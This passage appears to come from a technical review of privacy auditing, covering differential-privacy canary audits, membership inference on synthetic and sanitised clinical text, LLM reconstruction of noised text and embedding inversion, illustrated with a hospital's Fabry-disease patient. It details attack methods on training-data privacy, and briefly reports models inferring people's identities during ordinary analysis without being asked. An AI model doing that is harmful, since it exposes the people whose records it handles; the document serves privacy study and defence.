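4. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and makes no guess about the ones in between, which are the least certain.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and converts the count into a lower bound on ε.

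The conversion uses the limit of e^ε on how far a model can shift the odds of membership, again ignoring δ. The coin flip sets those odds at 1 to 1, so a guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit holds for each canary even if the auditor already knows how the other flips came out. The number of correct guesses therefore can't beat a series of independent tosses of a biased coin:

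Pr[at least v of r guesses are right] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε / (1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

Binomial(r, p) is the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The inequality holds however the canaries affect one another during training.

### From correct guesses to a bound

Suppose the auditor makes 200 guesses and gets 150 right. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to ε = ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1, but luck may have raised the accuracy. The auditor therefore tries different values of ε and, taking δ as zero, calculates the highest probability of 150 or more correct guesses that each value allows.

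| Assumed ε | Highest chance that a guess is right | Chance of 150 or more right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.01% |
| 0.82 | 69% | 5% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 30% |

Any ε below 0.82 makes the result less than 5% likely, so the auditor reports that ε is at least 0.8 with 95% confidence. The confidence level describes the method, not this model. If auditors tested many programs that met their privacy guarantees, the reported bound would exceed the true ε in at most 5% of the audits.

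The bound depends on the number of guesses as well as their accuracy. With 15 right out of 20, also 75%, the bound is only 0.18. With 1,500 right out of 2,000 it is 1.01. At 95% confidence and δ = 0, an auditor who never makes a mistake needs 10 guesses to refute ε = 1, 24 to refute ε = 2, 166 to refute ε = 4 and about 8,900 to refute ε = 8, so an audit with 200 canaries can't refute ε = 8, however badly the program leaks.

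A bound of 0.8 refutes a claim of ε = 0.5, but it does not support the hospital's claim of ε = 2. A stronger attack on the same model might guess correctly 190 times out of 200, which would give a bound of about 2.4 and refute the claim. A low bound may only mean that the attack was weak, so a hospital that wants a good result has an incentive to hire an auditor with a weak attack.

Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses in their experiments and reported the highest bound, which is common practice. They point out that this lowers the true confidence, because the best of several results is more likely to be high by chance. An auditor can avoid this by choosing the settings on one set of canaries and testing on another.

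### What the auditor can see

Steinke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures and used 5,000 canaries. Their strongest auditor was white-box, meaning it saw every training step, and it could insert gradients directly instead of pictures. Each canary gradient was zero everywhere except at one randomly chosen parameter, and no two canaries used the same parameter. After each step, the auditor measured how far the model had moved in each canary's direction, then added up these movements to get that canary's score.

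For models with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audits gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, inserting the canaries lowered accuracy from 78% to 76%.

A black-box auditor sees only the finished model, or only its answers. In the black-box experiments, the auditor could insert only pictures as canaries, some with wrong labels, and the bounds were much lower. Using few canaries gave too little evidence for a confident bound, but the model could not memorise them all when there were many. Adding ordinary training pictures also weakened these audits a lot, though it made no difference to the white-box ones. Steinke and colleagues suggest that the bounds may be lower because an outsider learns less than the proof allows for, or because the black-box attacks were poor.

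Most black-box audits use only the loss, so they give the same bound whether the hospital publishes the parameters or runs a query service that reveals probabilities.

A white-box audit is the better check on whether the hospital's program does what the DP-SGD proof requires, because the proof assumes an attacker who sees every step. A black-box audit estimates what an outsider could learn from the released model. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) gives a formula for predicting the result of an audit that uses only the final model, and the formula worked about as well for Gemma 2 fine-tuned on chat dialogues as for image classifiers. But a hospital can't assume that hiding the training steps protects its patients. Xiang and colleagues cite an experiment with contrived canaries in which hiding the steps did not strengthen the guarantee.

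### Canaries for language models

Companies that build language models have long inserted canaries made of random tokens into training data and found that their models memorise little. Yet researchers who try to extract training text from such models recover plenty of it. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the canaries. Extraction finds the text that a model memorises most easily, while a random string may be hard to learn.

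Their canaries consist of an ordinary passage followed by a secret, usually a single token. In a discharge note, the passage might be "The patient went home on" and the secret an unrelated word. They compared five ways of choosing the secret:

- Random: any token.
- Unigram: one of the rarest tokens in the training data.
- Bigram: a token that rarely follows the one before it.
- Model-based: the token that the original model considers least likely to come next.
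- New: a token added to the model's vocabulary for the audit, which appears nowhere else.

A language model has a separate list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts that list mainly when the token appears. If a token appears only in canaries, a single canary can noticeably change that token's list.

Panda and colleagues first fine-tuned ten models on chat dialogues without privacy protection. They used 1,000 canaries in a dataset of 36 million tokens, and the models saw each included canary about once. The test flagged a canary as included if its loss was low. The table gives the share of included canaries it caught at a 1% false-positive rate for four of the models.

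| Model | Random | Unigram | Bigram | Model-based | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4% | 11.4% | 20.2% | 6.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.8% | 56.0% | 59.0% | 50.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 15.0% | 19.2% | 7.2% | 49.6% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 44.2% | 49.6% | 52.4% | 39.2% | 28.2% |

The same simple loss test detects about ten times as many canaries on GPT-2 small and Qwen when the secret is a new token instead of a random one. A developer who tried only random canaries on these models would have concluded that they memorised almost nothing. But no single design is always best, and on Llama 3.2 new tokens did worse than random ones. Bigram canaries beat random ones on all ten models.

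Training settings also greatly changed the results. When Panda and colleagues raised Llama 3.2's learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the share of new-token canaries caught rose from 28.2% to 54.6%, and the model became slightly less accurate. They had trained the models to predict only the secret. When they also trained the models to predict the passage, as developers do in pre-training, the share fell from 49.6% to 13.2% for Qwen and from 42.4% to 1.0%, no better than guessing, for GPT-2 small.

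They then audited GPT-2 small after private fine-tuning with a claimed ε of 4, using the one-run method with 1,000 canaries and access only to the finished model's probabilities. The table gives the lower bounds at 95% confidence, averaged over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods.

| Canary | Average lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| New | 0.97 |
| Bigram | 0.54 |
| Unigram | 0.49 |
| Model-based | 0.23 |
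| Random | 0.09 |

Panda and colleagues describe this as the first audit of a language model to give a meaningful bound without training extra models, inserting gradients or watching the training. It needed favourable conditions, as the models were trained on each included canary about 100 times and the passages before the secrets were random tokens. On one dataset, random tokens gave a bound of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for real text. The bound on that dataset fell to zero when the models were trained on each canary only once, and also when they were trained to predict the passage as well as the secret.

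The audits also could not have refuted the claim. Panda and colleagues used 100 guesses, and at 99% confidence even 100 correct guesses would have given a bound of only 2.99. The audits measured how much an outsider could learn with this attack. A hospital would need a larger experiment to find out whether its software was broken.

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) automates the search for better canaries by sampling text from a language model at high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely words more often. The paper notes that canaries can be too strange. A good result is more reassuring to patients when the canaries resemble their notes, although such canaries are harder to detect. Auditors can also insert a canary several times to test how well the training hides a secret shared by a small group of records, like the consultant's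 phone number at the foot of 50 notes. The paper also includes a method for auditing synthetic text.

In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculate how a small change to each pixel of a canary image would affect the trained model, then adjust the pixels to make the included canaries easier to tell apart from the excluded ones. In some settings this more than doubled the audit's lower bound. They designed the canaries on a small model without privacy protection, and the canaries still worked on larger models trained with DP-SGD, so a hospital would not have to repeat its expensive training to design them. The method doesn't carry over directly to text, because an auditor can't change a word by a tiny amount.

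### The limits of one training run

The binomial bound can be exact when δ is zero. Suppose a program reports each coin flip correctly with probability e⁴ / (1 + e⁴), or 98.2%, and otherwise reports the opposite, so its ε is exactly 4. Steinke and colleagues calculate that 10,000 guesses at that accuracy give a lower bound on ε of 3.87.

DP-SGD uses bell-curve noise, and the one-run method does worse with this kind of noise. In a simplified example, Steinke and colleagues imagine 100,000 canaries whose scores follow a bell curve, with the curve for included canaries shifted by one standard deviation (μ = 1 in the Gaussian version of differential privacy). The exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Guessing on more canaries lowers the accuracy, and guessing on fewer makes it harder to rule out luck. The best compromise, 1,510 guesses with about 1,439 correct, gives a bound of only 2.675. *Privacy Audit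 as Bits Transmission* (2025) confirms that no choice of settings closes the gap for this noise.

Much of the loss comes from δ. Differential privacy allows each canary a δ chance of complete exposure, so 100,000 canaries at δ = 10⁻⁵ allow one exposure per run on average. A program could concentrate these exposures in a few runs, exposing no canaries in 95% of runs and 20 in the remaining 5%. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for having audited one of those bad runs. With only 71 wrong guesses out of 1,510, attributing 20 of the correct guesses to exposure makes a big difference. Steinke and colleagues consider such a program pathological, but they see no general way to rule it out.

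Canaries can also interfere with one another, which *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* identifies as the main barrier to the method's accuracy. If the effects of a thousand canaries overlap in the finished model, the auditor can't tell which canaries caused them. The bound is still valid, but it may be far below the true ε.

### Tighter bounds and their assumptions

Xiang and colleagues get a stronger lower bound on ε from the same guesses by calculating how accurate the most confident ones would be under a given amount of bell-curve noise. In the example above, a shift of 0.9 instead of 1 would produce about 1,412 correct answers among the 1,510 most confident guesses, so 1,439 would be a rare result. Such comparisons rule out shifts below about 0.95, so ε is at least about 4.1.

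The comparison treats the canaries as independent. Xiang and colleagues present a theorem that no program with the same guarantee can give an auditor more correct guesses than independent canaries would, which would make the method safe for any program. A counterexample shows that the theorem can't be true in general. Suppose a program reveals nothing in 80% of its runs, and in the other 20% reports every coin flip with 82% accuracy. For any single canary, this satisfies the guarantee μ = 1. At a false-positive rate of 3.6%, for example, a test would catch 16% of included canaries, and the guarantee allows 21%. With 1,000 canaries and a guess on each, the auditor would get about 820 right in one run out of five. Independent canaries with μ = 1 would give about 690, and practically never 800. The auditor would therefore reject a true claim with near-total confidence in a fifth of runs.

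DP-SGD adds independent noise to every parameter, so it probably behaves much more like the independent case. The tighter number is a reasonable estimate for a correct DP-SGD program. It is weaker evidence that a program violates its guarantee, because someone who suspects a bug can't assume that the program behaves normally.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further by not converting scores into guesses. Converting them loses information, because a very high score and one just above the cutoff both become the guess "in", even though the very high score is much stronger evidence. The auditor sees every training step and adds up each canary's signal over the whole run. Sums of many small random amounts tend to follow a bell curve, so the scores form two bell curves, one for included canaries and one for excluded ones.

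In the experiment, training took 2,500 steps, each canary had an 8.19% chance of entering each batch, and the noise was 2.62 times the clipping limit. After scaling, scores should average 0 for excluded canaries and √2500 × 0.0819, or about 4.1, for included ones, with a standard deviation of about 2.6 in both groups. The auditor estimates each group's average and spread from the 5,000 canaries, considers every pair of curves that fits the data at 95% confidence, and reports the smallest ε that any pair implies.

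On an image classifier with a proven ε of 8, the Gaussian method gave a lower bound of about 6.7. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.3, and a later method by Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.7. In Mahloujifar's version, the auditor puts the canaries in pairs, includes one from each pair and guesses which one was included. The Gaussian method also needs fewer canaries. It gave better bounds with 100 than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

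Its confidence level depends on the scores following bell curves and on the real training data not disturbing the parameters that the canaries use. Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores with simulations that contained no real data and found differences only in the extreme tails. They tested image classifiers with artificial gradients as canaries, so the 6.7 does not measure how well an outsider could trace a picture or a note.

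### Errors that audits catch

Audits have found real mistakes. For example, *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr et al., 2022) showed that an open-source program for private training did not satisfy its stated guarantee.

Agrawal and colleagues modelled three errors on documented failures like this one and planted them in a DP-SGD program with a claimed ε of 8. In the first, the program clipped gradients to a limit of C but added only enough noise for a limit of C/2. In the second, it ran twice as many training steps without adding more noise. In the third, each record entered batches twice as often as the privacy calculation assumed. The table gives the true ε and the lower bound from each auditor.

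| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Too little noise for the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An auditor finds an error only if the bound exceeds 8. The Gaussian method found all three errors, Mahloujifar's method found two and the original one-run method found none. A hospital that used the original method on the program with too little noise would have got a bound of 5.5, found no error and released a model with an ε of 22.

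The original bounds can still help reveal a fault, because the method gives 3.3 for a correct program and 5.5 for a faulty one. A hospital that also audited a trusted program, using the same settings, would notice that the new one leaks more than expected. This comparison doesn't prove a violation, but it is a good reason to inspect the code.

The Gaussian method suits all three errors because they change only the averages or spreads of the scores, which keep their bell-curve shape. The experiment doesn't show how well the method would handle an error that could break its assumptions, such as a reused random seed.

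### Audits without a training run

A patient group or a regulator usually can't insert canaries into a hospital's training data, and it may only get involved after the model is finished. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) audits a finished model using some texts known to be in its training data and others known to be outside it. For a large language model, these might be Wikipedia pages from before and after training, as in the WikiMIA benchmark.

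If records aren't assigned to the two groups by coin flips, the groups may differ in ways unrelated to the model. Cebere and colleagues point out that an audit that ignores this could report a leak even from a program that always produces the same output.

Their solution begins with a classifier that never sees the model. It estimates each text's propensity score, the chance that the text is a member judging only by its content. If a text has a score of 80%, the odds that it is a member are 4 to 1 before the auditor looks at the model. If the auditor is right about 90% of such texts, the odds are 9 to 1. The model therefore accounts for at most a factor of 9/4, which corresponds to an ε of 0.8. An audit that assumed even odds of membership would attribute the full factor of 9 to the model and report an ε of 2.2, before any allowance for chance.

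Cebere and colleagues use two corrections. One treats the difference between the groups as a separate leak and subtracts its effect from the total. This is cautious, but it can hide a real leak when the groups differ a lot. The other adjusts the guess for each text using that text's propensity score. In tests on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small, with generated text as non-members, audits that ignored the difference between the groups could give invalid bounds. The corrected audits gave valid bounds and still found leakage when the groups overlapped enough.

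The result depends on the propensity scores. If the classifier misses a subtle difference between the groups and the membership test picks it up, the auditor will wrongly attribute it to the model. Cebere and colleagues repeat the estimate on resampled data to account for uncertainty in the scores, and they reject classifiers that fit badly, but no check can guarantee that the classifier caught every difference. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi et al., 2025) instead uses random strings already present in some training data, such as cryptographic hashes, as canaries. An auditor can generate non-members in exactly the same format.

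## Tracing records through sanitised and synthetic text

A hospital can also keep its model private and release only text, such as cleaned discharge notes or artificial notes that the model wrote. An outsider then can't query the model or see its probabilities, and has to look for the Fabry patient in the fixed set of released notes.

### What each kind of cleaning promises

A hospital that follows Safe Harbor deletes the listed identifiers, but this doesn't guarantee anything about what a reader can infer from the remaining text. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no method of this kind can guarantee privacy, because whether a phrase is private depends on context. For example, "every two weeks" is harmless in a note about physiotherapy but revealing in a note about enzyme infusions. Software that deleted everything potentially revealing would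 leave almost no text.

Word-level differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee for each word. In the simplest version, a program goes through the note and either keeps each word or swaps it for a random one from its vocabulary. It is e^ε times as likely to output the original word as any other particular word. So, whichever word the doctor wrote, the probability of any given output changes by a factor of at most e^ε. With a vocabulary of V words, the program keeps the original with probability

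e^ε / (e^ε + V − 1).

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the chance of keeping the original word is about one in 7,400 at ε = 1 and 52% at ε = 10, so readable text requires a very large ε for each word. Many systems therefore use a weaker guarantee called metric differential privacy, which lets the probability of any output differ between two input words by a factor of up to e^(ε × d), where d is the distance in meaning between them. A program with this guarantee will often turn "infusion" into "injection" but rarely into "Tuesday". It hides which of two similar words the doctor used much better than it hides what the sentence is about.

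Neither version protects a whole note as strongly as it protects a single word. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that the ε of a text can grow in proportion to its number of words. For the metric version, *1-Diffractor* (2024) gives the exact factor for two texts of equal length, which is e raised to the power of ε times the sum of the distances between the words in each position. If two versions of the Fabry note differ in one word, at a distance of 1, the factor at ε = 2 is about 7.4. But a dozen words in the note might reflect the disease, including its name, the drug and the kidney problems. Hiding the diagnosis means hiding all twelve, and if each is replaced by a word at a distance of 1, the factor is e²⁴, or about 26 billion.

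The cleaned note also has the same number of words as the original, and there is no privacy guarantee between notes of different lengths. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* warns that a reported ε can look small even though the protection is weak, if the designer chooses a distance that grows with the length of the text.

Under document-level differential privacy, the probability of producing any given rewritten note differs by a factor of at most e^ε between any two original notes, whatever their lengths. So an outsider choosing among N equally likely originals for a rewritten note picks the right one with probability at most e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1). For 100,000 notes, that limit is 0.007% at ε = 2 and 2.9% at ε = 8.

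At ε = 2, any rewrite must be almost as likely to come from a note on a hip replacement as from the Fabry note, so it can preserve hardly any of the patient's medical history. A model trained privately on the whole collection can at least learn what many notes have in common.

### Undoing word-level noise

An attacker can often guess the original words from the text around them. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) describes the best possible attack, with and without context. Without context, the attacker scores each possible original word by multiplying how common it is by the probability that the sanitisation program would turn it into the word in the cleaned text. With context, the attacker replaces the word's general frequency with its probability in that sentence.

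Suppose a cleaned note reads "the patient receives enzyme lamp every two weeks". At ε = 2, the noise can shift the odds between two candidate words by a factor of at most 7.4. If the rest of the sentence makes "infusion" a hundred times as likely as the next candidate, the attacker will still choose "infusion", so the word is exposed even though the privacy guarantee holds.

Language models are good at reconstructing sanitised text. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave commercial and open models text that a word-level method had altered. On passages from the WikiMIA benchmark, the recovery rate was 72% for Llama 2, 82% for Llama 3, 91% for GPT-4o and 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had probably read these passages, which come from Wikipedia, so part of their success may be recall. They wouldn't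 have that advantage with a hospital's notes, although stock phrases in the notes would be easy to restore.

The hospital can use the same ability for protection. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) found that having a language model reconstruct the noisy text before release could improve both its quality and its privacy. This step uses only the noisy text, so it doesn't weaken the formal guarantee.

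### Matching cleaned notes to what someone knows

The New York experiment described earlier started from a cleaned note and looked for the patient. A neighbour or relative works in the other direction, because they know the patient and want to find her note. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on MedQA, a collection of patient descriptions from American medical licensing exams:

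1. A language model split each description into single facts.
2. The attacker received three random facts about one patient, reworded so that exact phrases wouldn't match.
3. A search program looked for the cleaned record closest in meaning to each fact, and the record with the most matches won.
4. A language model compared the chosen record with the original, fact by fact, to measure how much of the content the attacker had obtained.

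They also measured how useful the cleaned text was by giving it to a language model and asking the exam question that went with it. The table shows the results for different cleaning methods.

| Cleaning method | Correct record found | Original content obtained | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal details | 79% | 74% | 67% |
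| GPT-4o removes details, then paraphrases | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Software finds revealing phrases and makes them vaguer | 55% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o repeatedly guesses personal attributes and edits the text | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Description deleted | – | – | 44% |

The Azure tool removed names, addresses and dates but left the medical and social history almost untouched, so its output was still nearly as useful for the exam and exposed nearly all of its content to the attacker. Not all of the 74% comes from the cleaned file. The three facts alone revealed about 20% of the content, because some facts imply others.

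The test favours the attacker in two ways. Exam writers make their patients distinctive, while hospital notes often resemble one another. The three facts given to the attacker could also be laboratory results that a neighbour wouldn't know. When the attacker instead received the first three facts, typically age, sex and main complaint, the match rate after Azure's cleaning fell from 79% to 62%.

Neither point helps the Fabry patient much. A neighbour may know that she has an infusion every two weeks, has kidney trouble and recently gave up teaching. None of these is a Safe Harbor identifier. If only one note in the file fits these facts, the neighbour can read the rest of that note, including anything the patient told her doctor in confidence.

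Rewriting the notes with a modern model doesn't solve this. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, randomly split several collections in half and had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite one half, with instructions to leave out personal details and avoid copying sentences. They measured how close each original was to its nearest rewritten text, looking only at the 5% of records least like the others. This distance distinguished rewritten records from held-back ones with an AUC of 0.93 for comments on *New York Times* articles and 0.86 for tweets, but only 0.53 for a set of financial documents. The high figures aren't surprising, since a rewrite that preserves a text's meaning will resemble it. But the model also didn't always follow its instructions. In one collection, the rewritten texts contained 121 personal details that each belonged to only one record, and 116 of these came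 from the rewritten half.

An attacker who knows nothing about the patient can have a language model search the web. According to *AgentDoxx* (2026), an earlier system identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews about their work that the AI company Anthropic had released. Scientists publish the research they describe, so a search can match the two, but most patients have no such public record. The Fabry patient would be easier to find if she had written about her infusions in a patients' forum. *AgentDoxx* also cites Ko and colleagues (2026), who reported models inferring identities during ordinary analysis without being asked. A researcher who only wants a summary of cleaned notes might therefore receive a name.

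### Traces in synthetic text

The hospital can instead fine-tune a model on its notes and publish only new notes that the model writes. No single synthetic note corresponds to the Fabry patient's, but her note may still have slightly changed the wording of the whole collection.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, looked for such changes. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B with LoRA on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews or 120,000 news articles and had it write the same number of new texts. The training data included about half of 1,000 canaries, with several copies of each. Their best test used only the synthetic text. It counted pairs of neighbouring words and estimated the probability that word b follows word a as

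(count of "a b" + 1) / (count of "a" + V),

where V is again the size of the vocabulary. Suppose "enzyme" appears 40 times in the synthetic notes. If "infusion" follows it five times when the Fabry note was in the training data and twice when it was not, the estimate doubles, from 3/20,040 to 6/20,040. The test multiplies the estimates for all the word pairs in the record, so many small shifts can add up. It then divides the result by the average from four reference models.

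When the canaries were ordinary texts from the same source and each had 12 copies, the test reached an AUC of 0.74 on film reviews and 0.68 on news. A test with access to the model reached 0.91 and 0.99. In another comparison, a canary with 16 copies was about as easy to detect from synthetic text as one with one or two copies was from the model.

In the film-review experiment, each canary had 50 words. About 30 of its word pairs appeared somewhere in the synthetic text when the model had trained on that canary, compared with 28 when it had not. Runs of eight words from a canary almost never appeared in either case, so a search for copied sentences would have missed the leak.

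The strange canaries that work best for auditing a model directly worked worst for auditing its synthetic text. A model may memorise a nearly random string, but it won't produce it when asked for a film review, and the AUC fell towards 0.5 as canaries became stranger. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary opening with an unlikely ending, so that the model would generate text similar to the opening and then repeat traces of the ending. On film reviews, this raised the AUC to 0.76, from 0.67 for fully artificial canaries. The gain over fully ordinary text (0.74) is about the size of the sampling error.

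### A second model as the detector

Word pairs capture only a small part of what training changes. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google looked for the other changes by training another language model on the synthetic text. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model for one pass over about 466,000 Enron emails, which US regulators made public while investigating the energy company.

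They generated their canaries by asking Gemma for a realistic internal email from an American energy company around the year 2000. They varied the temperature, which makes unlikely words more common as it rises. A word that is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 10 times as likely at temperature 2. At 0.8 the model wrote plausible messages about a delayed propane delivery. At 2 the emails began sensibly but then broke down, and at 3 they were mostly a jumble of words from many languages. This method needs no private emails, so auditors can read the canaries and insert several copies without exposing anyone.

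The best temperature depended on how much the model could memorise. When a smaller Gemma was fine-tuned using LoRA with very few added parameters, it memorised emails written at temperatures of 0.8 to 1 most strongly. With sixteen times as many added parameters, it memorised those written at a temperature of 2 most strongly. Canaries that are too strange can therefore make a model fine-tuned with few added parameters look safer than it is.

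For the main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues made 6,000 canaries of each type, inserted a random 3,000 into the training data, usually with ten copies each, and held out the other 3,000. The fine-tuned model generated 100,000 synthetic emails. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on these emails for five passes and scored each canary by how much more likely it was under this second model than under the original. Training the second model took about as much computing as fine-tuning the first.

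The table gives the share of inserted canaries that each test caught at a 1% false-positive rate, using only the synthetic emails.

| Canary type | Word pairs, 10 copies | Second model, 10 copies | Second model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma emails, temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% | 2.4% |
| Gemma emails, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% | 2.8% |
| Real opening, unlikely ending | 1.8% | 17.2% | 2.1% |
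| Real emails kept out of training | 1.4% | 12.3% | not tested |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% | not tested |

The word-pair test did little better than guessing, partly because it ran without the reference models that Meeus and colleagues had used. The second model did far better with ten copies. It could even complete some canaries from their openings, although it was trained only on the synthetic emails, which did not contain them. Access to the fine-tuned model still gave a much stronger test, which perfectly identified the canaries generated at the highest temperatures but not those made of random tokens. Keeping the model private and publishing 100,000 texts instead therefore protected the records considerably.

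Mitchell and colleagues also summarise the leak with the Gaussian parameter μ, which reached 2.5. This is the highest value over many cutoffs. A test with μ = 2.5 at every cutoff would catch 57% of canaries at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with the 33% measured, so the rates in the table are a better guide to what an outsider could do.

For the Fabry note, the number of copies matters most. If it appears once, the results for three copies suggest that the second model would have almost no chance of detecting it. But if doctors had pasted a paragraph of the patient's history into ten notes, that paragraph would be closer to the ten-copy canaries. The real emails are the nearest comparison for ordinary clinical prose, and the test detected about one in eight of them. Mitchell and colleagues always released 100,000 emails, so their results don't show how the leak grows with the size of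 the release. A hospital that kept publishing new notes would in effect let outsiders sample the model without limit.

Whereas canaries only stand in for real patients, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested real records, including 604 hospital discharge summaries. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and focused on patients with unusual combinations of diagnoses, inserting each summary only once. An attacker with only the synthetic summaries reached an AUC of 0.62. An attacker who could also run the hospital's whole procedure on other data reached 0.77 and identified 28% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. In a separate test on European legal documents, the attack identified 50% of the unusual records and 12% of randomly chosen ones at the same false-positive rate. The Fabry patient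 is probably more exposed than an average patient.

### When the fine-tuning is differentially private

If the hospital fine-tunes its model with DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee also covers everything the model writes. However many synthetic notes the hospital publishes, nothing an outsider computes from them, including a second model trained on them, can reveal more about a record than the private model's ε allows. The guarantee applies to single notes, so a paragraph pasted into ten training notes gets much weaker protection.

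In experiments, private fine-tuning consistently removes most of the measurable leak. For the patients with unusual diagnoses, the AUC of the stronger attacker fell from 0.77 to 0.56 at ε = 4. Sun and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains at every ε they tried and that a tenth of the records accounts for about 40% of it. Both findings are weaker than they sound. Each AUC rests on about 50 members and 50 non-members, so chance moves it by around 0.05, and Sun and colleagues report the best of 32 scores for each setting. A release with no leak could therefore produce an AUC of about 0.56. On the most atypical discharge summaries, the best AUC was 0.59 at ε = 4 and 0.63 at ε = 0.5, although stronger privacy should have lowered it. The 40% figure could also be due to chance. If every record's measured leakage were normally distributed noise around zero, the top tenth would still account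 for about 44% of the positive total.

Amin and colleagues checked synthetic text for personal details that belonged to only one record. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on half of a set of invented financial documents and generated 100,000 texts. When they trained the model without privacy protection, the texts contained 763 such details, 492 from the training half and 271 from the half the model had never seen. They call the 271 matches phantom disclosures, because the model produced them from general knowledge or by luck. Counting all 763 matches as leaks would have greatly overstated the leakage. With DP-SGD at ε = 10, there were only 26 matches, 15 from the training half and 11 from the other, a difference that chance easily explains.

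Even under differential privacy, a synthetic record can harm someone whose data it wasn't based on. For example, a model could use textbook knowledge alone to write a note about a woman with Fabry disease who has infusions every two weeks, but a reader whose neighbour has the same disease and treatment might be sure that the note describes her.

Private training also makes synthetic text worse. Xin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write new patient descriptions for the exam questions. Without privacy protection, an attacker obtained 48% of the original content from the synthetic descriptions, and a language model that read them answered 61% of the questions correctly. At ε = 1,024, which guarantees practically nothing, the attacker obtained only 10%, but accuracy fell to 42%, slightly below the 44% the model achieved with no description. One synthetic patient was in good general health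 but had tenderness throughout the back and limbs. A newer model than GPT-2 would probably write better descriptions under the same protection. The 61% may also be too high, since the prompt for each description included the correct answer to the question.

The guarantee covers the synthetic notes only if the hospital doesn't use the real ones again while producing them. Staff might prompt the private model with the opening lines of real notes to get more realistic text, or compare the output with the originals and publish the closest matches. Either step uses the patients' records again without counting that use in ε, and could put the Fabry patient's details into the release even though the training was private.

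## Tracing records through embeddings, gradients, prompts and retrieval

A hospital can use the Fabry note without fine-tuning a model on it or publishing any text. Its software might index the note for search, or paste it into a model's prompt to help answer a doctor's question. The hospital might also train a model jointly with other hospitals and send out numbers computed from the note. All of these uses leave traces outside the finished model, and some of those traces are much easier to follow than the ones in its parameters.

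### Recovering text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To search its notes by meaning, a hospital can embed each note and each query, then return the notes whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Some organisations send only the embeddings to an outside search company and keep the text themselves, believing that nobody can recover the text from the numbers.

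Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, showed that this belief was wrong. They recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence from its embedding, though not their order, and could identify a text's author after training on a handful of labelled examples. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, then recovered whole passages with a method called Vec2Text:

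1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages with the same embedding model and trains a language model to turn embeddings back into text.
2. This model makes a first guess at the hidden text.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the target embedding.
4. A second model, which sees the guess and the difference between the two embeddings, writes a corrected guess. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4.

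The attack's first guess never exactly matched a 32-token Wikipedia passage, but after 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidates as it went, the attack recovered 92% of the passages exactly. With a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages averaging 81 tokens. Morris and colleagues also tested the attack on the first 32 tokens of real hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted invented names. It recovered 89% of the full names and 26% of the 32-token excerpts word for word.

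An attacker probably could not recover the exact wording of the 1,500-token Fabry note from a single embedding of the whole note. But search software usually splits documents into chunks and embeds each one, and an attacker can recover more of the note when the chunks are shorter.

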